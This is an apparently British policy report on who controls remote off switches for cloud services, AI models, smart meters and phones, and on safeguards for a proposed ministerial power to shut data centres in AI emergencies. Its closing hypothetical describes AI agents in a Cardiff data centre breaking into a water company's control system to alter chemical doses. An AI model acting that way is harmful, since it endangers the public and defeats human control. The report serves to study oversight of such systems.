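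In April, Green MP Berry (2026) and a group of colleagues urged ministers to prepare British digital systems for interference by a foreign government. The UK government's *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response*, on the same subject, describes a new team that gathers data on where public technology spending is concentrated. It also promises a National Cloud Strategy in July 2026. Onwurah's new clause 18 would have required a public review of the risks from having so few cloud providers, but she did not press it to a vote.

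Cloud companies have cut off customers for political reasons. In July 2025 the American company Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi and Microsoft restored the services within days, but a refinery cannot easily wait for a court hearing.

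The case MPs had in mind on 16 June had arisen a week earlier, when the Trump administration issued an export control directive covering two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Onwurah said the directive withdrew foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, while Melanie Ward said that nobody outside the United States was to have access. These accounts differ on whether foreigners in the United States and Americans abroad would lose access. In the end, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

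The two MPs drew different lessons from the order. Ward, who supported new clause 12, took it as a sign of how dangerous the models had become, since even an administration reluctant to regulate had stepped in. Onwurah saw it as proof that a foreign government's decision could derail British plans to use AI in public services. Both views are reasonable, but Ward's favours governments having a switch, while Onwurah's is about the consequences for a country without one.

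The order shut Britain out only temporarily, since AISI again had the major American models by October. A hospital that had built a service on Fable 5 in May would have needed a replacement model in June. Switching models is awkward but usually feasible, because several companies sell models of similar ability. By contrast, moving a department's records out of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud can take years.

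### Switches that the British state asked for

The Government has also promoted remote off switches in Britain. When it planned the national rollout of smart meters, it required electricity meters to contain a switch that suppliers can operate remotely. Suppliers can use it to disconnect a home without sending an engineer, or to move indebted customers to prepayment.

In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the Cambridge University security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria objected to electricity meters with remote switches. They argued that a hostile state planning a cyber-attack would want to stop a country's electricity. Power stations and transmission lines had become harder to attack, but the meters would open another route. An attacker who obtained the keys to the switches could cut power to millions of homes, then change the meters' software so that the supplier could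 not restore it. Anderson and Fuloria compared this to a nuclear strike.

Repair would take nine months if 10,000 engineers each replaced ten meters a day across 27 million homes. Anderson and Fuloria suggested remedies including shared control like that used in nuclear command systems, limits on how many homes anyone could disconnect at once, and a way to override the switch locally.

GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became closely involved in the design, and the later system includes versions of the first two remedies. A supplier must sign a disconnection command with its own key. The Data Communications Company, which carries messages to the meters, must authenticate the command separately before a meter will act on it. The company can also hold back commands if a supplier suddenly sends far more than usual. An attacker would have to breach two organisations, and even then could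 not easily disconnect the whole country in one night. Householders did not get a general override, because a customer who owed money could use it to undo a lawful disconnection.

These protections guard against a stolen key, but not against a supplier that uses its switch lawfully but harshly. In early 2023 a Times investigation found agents for British Gas forcing their way into vulnerable customers' homes to fit prepayment meters. Ofgem, the energy regulator, stopped suppliers from doing this and later allowed it again under stricter rules, which also cover remotely switching smart meters to prepayment. Anderson and Fuloria had asked mostly about foreign attackers, but for many poorer households their own supplier was the more immediate danger.

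The police want a kill switch for stolen phones. In 2013 prosecutors in New York and San Francisco, joined by Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, pressed phone makers to let owners disable stolen handsets. That year Apple introduced Activation Lock, which makes a stolen iPhone unusable without the owner's password. The campaigners reported in 2015 that iPhone thefts in London had halved in the year after the lock was introduced.

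Thieves adapted by selling phones for parts, tricking owners into giving up their passwords and snatching phones while they were unlocked. By 2024 Londoners were losing about 80,000 phones a year to theft. British mobile networks block a handset when its owner reports it stolen, but the block has little effect overseas, and the Metropolitan Police told Onwurah's committee in June 2025 that around three-quarters of stolen phones went abroad. The police asked Apple and Google to use serial numbers to block stolen handsets from their services worldwide.

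A worldwide block would be a far stronger switch, and the companies would control it instead of the owner. Apple told the committee that criminals already pose as owners to get accounts closed, sometimes for blackmail, and feared that a block would give them another way to target owners. Requiring a police crime number would reduce that risk, although it is easy to report a false theft. Neither company agreed to the proposal at the hearing. Both have mainly worked on strengthening the owner's lock, for example by adding checks before anybody can change a password away from home.

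### Who should hold the switch

All these systems have a remote switch, and what differs is who can use it and who can prevent its misuse.

| System | Who can switch it off | What would prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yutong bus | The maker, through its update channel | The operator, if it blocks or checks updates |
| John Deere machine | The manufacturer or its dealer | The contract and the courts |
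| Cloud account | The cloud company, sometimes on a government's order | A second supplier that is ready to take over |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, on the American government's order | Nobody in Britain |
| Smart meter | The energy supplier, with the Data Communications Company's authentication | The second key, limits on volume and Ofgem's rules |
| iPhone | The owner, and Apple to some extent | The owner's password |

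Banning a component is the most drastic remedy. In 2020 ministers told British networks to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G by the end of 2027. They estimated that this would cost up to £2 billion and delay the rollout by two to three years. Modules are cheaper than phone masts, but they are in far more places, and an engineer may have to open or replace each device. A ban on new purchases costs much less. It makes most sense for equipment that will stay in the electricity grid for decades, where a few non-Chinese makers can supply the part.

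Inspection sounds cheaper, and the Ministry of Defence already judges the use of modules "on a case-by-case basis", according to Parallel Parliament's *China* (2026). Britain tried inspection on a large scale from 2010, when a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury, overseen by British officials, began examining the company's equipment. Its oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the networks. The maker of a bus can also change its software through an update after an inspector has approved it.

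Under local control, the operator puts its own system between the device and the maker, and nothing reaches the device until the operator lets it through. Ruter chose this approach, with firewalls and tougher terms for future purchases. An operator can also try each update on a few vehicles first. If a city with 300 buses tests an update on ten of them for a fortnight, an update that stops buses at once will stop only ten. An update written to wait for a month would still get through, so testing reduces the danger without removing it. Slow approval also leaves known flaws open, and a small bus company may have nobody qualified to judge the updates.

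The most far-reaching option is to give the owner control of the switch. The maker would still write and sign updates, but the device would accept them only if the owner signed them too. The smart meter's two keys show that this can work on a large scale. Owners need not lose the benefits of a remote lock, since the dealership in Melitopol owned the stolen machines and would have locked them itself. But owners would have to protect their keys, and a hacker might steal one from a careless bus company. Makers will also resist giving up access that brings them repair work and data. A single council has little power to insist, but Transport for London or the NHS could write the requirement into its contracts without waiting for Parliament.

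For most connected devices, local control seems the best place to start. It is quicker than a ban, it does not depend on knowing what the Chinese government intends, and it protects users if a manufacturer in a friendly country is hacked. Ministers could reserve bans for equipment that owners cannot isolate.

None of these protections work for a service that runs on somebody else's computers. A hospital cannot control Anthropic's data centre, so it needs a tested alternative, such as a second supplier under contract or a downloaded model that it can run on its own machines. A downloaded model may be weaker than the best American ones, but no foreign government can withdraw it.

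## Who would decide, and who would check the decision

A bus company in Britain has few ways to challenge a foreign manufacturer's decision to stop one of its buses, whereas Parliament and the courts could both question a British minister's decision to close a data centre. Clement-Jones presented the Lords version of the power as a democratically accountable last resort, according to TechRadar. Whether that description was fair depends on the power's safeguards, which Sobel had drafted for new clause 12.

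### What new clause 12 required of the minister

Under the text that UK Parliament published, the Secretary of State would have made the decision without needing a colleague's agreement, a judge's approval or expert advice. The safeguards would have applied only afterwards, and they differed between the clause's two powers.

The main power was the shutdown direction. After giving one, the minister had seven days to report to Parliament on the direction and the reasons for it, and had to try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House had to approve the direction, so a debate could have ended without a vote while the building stayed closed. The clause also did not require Parliament to return from a recess, so a shutdown in early August might not have been debated until September.

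The other power, for enforcement, let officials step in themselves if they suspected that an operator was breaking the rules on preparation. They then had to give the operator written reasons and tell it that it could apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, vary or cancel the officials' requirements, impose additional ones, and order compensation.

The clause required officials to give notice only when they had used the enforcement power, and only after they had acted. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction had no right under the clause to written reasons or a hearing. The text does not support Sobel's description of the court's role as covering any direction, or Computer Weekly's report that the Government would have to give operators as much notice as possible of a shutdown so that they could challenge it in the High Court.

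Sobel was partly right, because anyone affected by a minister's decision can ask the High Court for judicial review, and new clause 12 did not change that. An operator could have telephoned the duty judge at night and asked for an urgent order. But in judicial review the judge considers whether the minister acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and does not usually remake the decision. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess ministers on national security, and they rarely award damages. The sponsors could have given operators what Sobel described by applying the notice and court provisions to shutdown directions as well.

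The clause's other two safeguards did little to restrain the minister. One set conditions for reopening a data centre, but these applied to its operator. The other required six-monthly reports on the causes of AI emergencies, which might have helped MPs to foresee one but did not have to cover how ministers had used the power. A mistaken shutdown might therefore have received one debate and no further examination.

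### How the checks compare

The table compares these safeguards with those for a clause 43 direction (the main kind of Part 4 direction) and for regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. Judicial review is available in every case.

| | New clause 12: shutdown direction | New clause 12: enforcement | Part 4: clause 43 direction | Civil Contingencies Act regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of State | Secretary of State, or a person the minister designates | Secretary of State or, under the Government's amendments, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay |
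| Time limit | None | None | None, though ministers can vary or revoke it | Seven days after ministers lay them unless both Houses approve; 30 days at most |
| Parliament's role | Report within seven days, then a debate in each House | None | Receives a copy, unless national security prevents it | Must approve them, and can amend or cancel them |
| Court's role | Judicial review | High Court can confirm, vary, cancel or add requirements | Judicial review | Judicial review, including on human rights grounds |
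| Compensation | None | High Court can order it | None | Optional |

The Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers the widest powers and has the strictest checks. If Parliament is on a long break when ministers make emergency regulations, it has to meet within five days. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but they need Parliament's approval each time.

New clause 12 would have given ministers much less power, which is a fair reason for lighter checks. Its sponsors could still have copied the rule that the order ends unless Parliament approves it. The minister could have acted just as quickly under that rule, and Parliament would have voted on the order as well as holding the promised debate.

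### Will Parliament see a Part 4 direction?

Narayan offered Part 4 directions as the alternative to new clause 12, so the safeguards on those directions now matter more than those in the clause. On 10 February 2026 Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, asked whether "some mechanism of Parliament" could still scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted on national security grounds, and Narayan answered "Yes".

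Narayan was more cautious in a letter to the committee of 19 February, writing that the Government would lay copies of directions in Parliament by default. Where national security made that impossible, other options "could be used", such as letting parliamentarians read a direction in a private room or briefing individual shadow ministers. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Spencer raised a point of order on 24 February, objecting that "will" is different from "could". The Chair left it to Spencer to tell the committee whether Narayan had clarified the remarks.

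Spencer was right to press the point. Narayan's "Yes" meant that somebody in Parliament would see every direction, but under the letter, ministers decide whether anyone in Parliament sees a direction and, if so, who. A shadow minister who learns of a direction in a private briefing may be unable to tell colleagues about it or ask for a debate.

The Government has a good reason for keeping some directions from the public. A direction might describe a weakness that a power company has not yet repaired, and Narayan told the same sitting that a published list of such weaknesses would be "an asset to malicious actors". That does not justify keeping a direction from every parliamentarian. Spencer pointed out that Parliament already has the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can read secret material. The Bill could require ministers to send that committee every direction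 they withhold from Parliament.

The Government's own amendments, in the list that UK Parliament published on 4 September, would require more openness about vendor-related directions, which concern an organisation's suppliers. Ministers would have to publish a notice of each one, though they could leave out anything that might harm national security or do unreasonable commercial damage. They would also have to tell Parliament every year how many they had given, varied and revoked, and what kinds of service were involved. The annual count has no exception for secrecy, but it leaves out clause 43 directions, which are the closest thing in the Bill to a shutdown order. Ministers could therefore give a clause 43 direction in secret without Parliament ever learning that it existed. Adding these directions to the annual count would be a simple fix and would reveal very little.

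### What two Lords committees recommended

Two House of Lords committees reported on the Bill in July, before any peer had tabled a shutdown power. Both dealt with ministers' powers, and their recommendations are relevant to how Parliament might design a shutdown power.

The Constitution Committee, which examines how Bills affect the way the country is governed, recommended on 1 July a right of appeal on the merits, meaning judges could look at the evidence and replace the minister's decision with their own. Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to create this right. A company would have 28 days to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court that hears many challenges to government decisions, and would not have to pay any penalty in the meantime. The tribunal could hear secret evidence without the company or its lawyers present, but someone else would represent the company's interests.

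A company could appeal against a minister's formal finding that it had disobeyed a direction, and against any penalty, but not against the direction itself. A data centre operator that cut the power at once and lost its customers would have nothing to appeal against, while one that refused could put its case to judges. New clause 12 had the same oddity. The committee's proposal would work well for a slow dispute about replacing a supplier, where a company can reasonably hold out while it argues. In an emergency, it would be better to give the right of appeal to companies that obey.

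Lloyd, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords, took until 20 October to reply to the report, according to UK Parliament. Lord Strathclyde, who chairs the committee, wrote back two days later, and Lloyd replied again on 30 October. Strathclyde's quick response suggests Lloyd's first letter had not satisfied the committee.

The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee checks whether Bills give ministers too much power to make law by themselves. Its *7th Report* (2026), published on 21 July, dealt with this Bill and eight others. In response to its recommendations, Clement-Jones tabled two amendments to stop ministers from using regulations to change checks on themselves. One would protect the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for codes of practice, and the other would protect the requirements for what ministers' regular reports on the legislation must cover.

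New clause 12 would probably have troubled the committee more, because it left so much of the power to regulations. The Government has to justify each power to make regulations in its own Bills. DSIT's *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) explains why ministers want each one in the original Bill and what procedure Parliament would follow. A backbench amendment does not need a memorandum, so nobody had to explain why ministers, rather than Parliament, should decide how a shutdown would work.

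The Government also added powers after the committee reported. The *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) supplements the earlier papers and covers the amendments that ministers tabled in August, which created the vendor-related directions.

### Who could supply the evidence

A careful procedure is little use if the minister has the facts wrong. Before closing a data centre, the minister needs to know which computers are under attack, whether an AI system is involved, where it is running and who else would lose service, and no single British body knows all of that.

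The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, is best placed to trace an attack. Narayan assured MPs in February that GCHQ's advice would inform any use of the Part 4 powers, but did not cite any duty in the Bill. According to Pinsent Masons, organisations will have to report incidents to the centre within 24 hours and send a full account within 72 hours. These deadlines are reasonable for a company in a crisis, but the first report could easily arrive after the minister has had to decide.

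AISI knows more about what a particular model can do. It can also warn the top of government without any statute, as its November letter to Burnham showed. But it has no legal right to examine a model. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, tabled three amendments on giving it statutory powers, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Mondaq. Clement-Jones wanted to go further and let AISI set standards, inspect companies and enforce the rules.

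Such powers would be most useful before an emergency. Testing an unfamiliar model takes days or weeks, so AISI could do little with one it first heard of during the emergency. If it had already tested the model, it might be able to say within minutes whether the model could do what the National Cyber Security Centre suspected.

The Government objects that compulsion could backfire. In early December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said that developers must allow independent testing of their models. Asked whether the law should force them to, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied that Britain might then lose access to models built in America and China, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He argued that regulation with "no one to regulate" would be as bad as no regulation.

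Reynolds has a point, since Britain is a small part of the world market and a company could decide that complying was not worth the trouble. But relying on goodwill has the same weakness, as AISI lost access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September when there was no such law. A developer would also lose more by leaving Britain than by letting AISI run its tests, and Parliament could limit the duty to models that run in British data centres or that essential services use.

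The Commons business committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Keeping AISI apart from the regulator has a practical benefit, because companies will be less open with testers who can also shut them down.

Ofcom, which will regulate data centres under the Bill, could keep a list of the hospitals, banks and emergency services that depend on each large site, so that a minister could see at once which of them a closure would affect. Operators would have to keep the list up to date, and Ofcom would have to guard it closely because attackers could use it to choose targets. Natalie Black of Ofcom told MPs in February that data centres were "quite a substantial increase in responsibilities" and that Ofcom was already visiting sites to get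 to know the industry, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2026).

Lord Birt proposed replacing the separate regulators with an Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules. He complained that the Bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. Lord Holmes, who had once proposed a single AI regulator in a private member's bill, supported him. With a single regulator, officials would have one body to call instead of several if an attack spread from a data centre to hospitals and a water company. But the Government rejects the idea, and a reorganisation would take years, during which experienced staff might leave. Ministers can already call the National Cyber Security Centre about the attack itself, so a new office would help most in the months before an emergency.

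### A direction given at two in the morning

The question of how to check such a power outlasted new clause 12. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A minister using any such power may have to act quickly on information that very few people can see.

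Suppose that at 02:00 on a Sunday in August an allied intelligence agency warns GCHQ that AI agents running in a data centre near Cardiff have broken into a water company's control system and will start changing the chemical doses at 05:00. The warning comes from an informant whose life would be in danger if the details became public. The agents are on two racks, but the data centre's operator cannot tell which, so it would have to shut down the whole building, which also holds a hospital trust's records. The operator will obey a legal order, but it will not shut down voluntarily on evidence that officials cannot show it.

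Under new clause 12, the minister could have signed a direction by 02:30, because the agents had already compromised the water company. A report to Parliament would have been due by the following Sunday, and the clause had no exception for secret information. The minister would probably have written that the Government had "reliable intelligence", and MPs would have had little more information when they returned in September. With a clause 43 direction, the minister could withhold even that from them. Emergency regulations would bring Parliament back within five days, but officials could make them before 05:00 only if they had drafted them in advance.

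**Requiring a judge's approval within 48 hours** would let the minister act first and then have someone independent review the secret file. The Investigatory Powers Act already works this way for urgent surveillance warrants. A minister can issue one immediately, but a Judicial Commissioner must review it within three working days, and it ends if the commissioner refuses. Knowing that a judge would read the file would also give the minister a good reason to keep a proper record.

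But 48 hours is a long time for a hospital to be without its records. If closing a large data centre costs other people £200 million a day, the rough figure used earlier, a mistaken order would cost them £400 million by the time a judge cancelled it at the 48-hour limit, or £100 million with a 12-hour limit. An order against one customer's racks does far less harm, so 48 hours would be acceptable in that case. Judges can work within either limit because courts already have duty judges at night for urgent cases.

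**Automatic expiry** would end the order after, say, 24 hours unless the minister renewed it. This is easy to do and protects against orders that officials forget to lift, but it is a weak check on a minister who insists on a mistaken order, because the same minister can renew it. It could also be dangerous in this example, because if nobody had found the two racks by 02:30 on Monday, the power would come back on and the agents might restart. The order should therefore expire for the rest of the building as soon as engineers have isolated the suspect machines. If they have not, the minister should have to renew it openly.

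**Requiring two ministers' consent** would add perhaps 20 minutes at that hour and would guard against a minister who panicked or had a private motive. It would not protect the hospital against bad intelligence, because both ministers would be reading the same note from GCHQ. The Government's amendment on the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster instead lets either of two ministers use the Part 4 powers alone. That is sensible if one of them is on a flight, but it makes an order easier to give.

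**Advice from an expert body** is the check most likely to catch a technical mistake before it does any damage. An engineer at the National Cyber Security Centre might notice, for example, that officials had misidentified the source of suspicious traffic. Waiting for advice could delay an urgent order, so the law could require the minister to ask for it but allow the order to go ahead if none arrived within an hour. The minister would have to record the advice and any reason for rejecting it. AISI could give the advice on the model, but it is a government body, and its staff might find it hard to contradict a minister in an emergency. A statutory duty to advise and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss would help.

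**Letting a regulator give the order** would take the decision away from ministers, as the Commons committee recommended. A regulator has less to gain politically from acting or from waiting. But in the Cardiff case the decision-maker has to weigh the water supply against a hospital, and voters can remove a minister who gets that wrong. The committee's regulator seems better suited to the weeks before an emergency, when there is time to examine a company's safety claims.

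Of these five designs, only the regulator is a British proposal for stopping AI systems. The other four are illustrations, although British law uses versions of some of them elsewhere. The Government has accepted a time limit for urgent regulations that bring new organisations under Part 4, but not for the directions themselves.

Several of the designs would work together. In the Cardiff case, the minister could ask for technical advice at 02:05, call a second minister and sign at 02:30, which would delay the order by about half an hour. The water company would be safe by 05:00 if the intelligence was right and the agents had no copy elsewhere. A judge would have until 14:30 to confirm or cancel the closure, and the Intelligence and Security Committee would receive the file that week.

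The judge, both ministers and the committee would still be relying on the same source. Once engineers had found the two racks, the disks would provide better evidence, because they would show whether the agents had been inside the water company's systems. New clause 12 would have required roughly this kind of investigation before the data centre reopened, but it gave the work to the operator, which might have its own mistakes to hide. The clause also did not require anyone to tell Parliament or the hospital what the investigation found.
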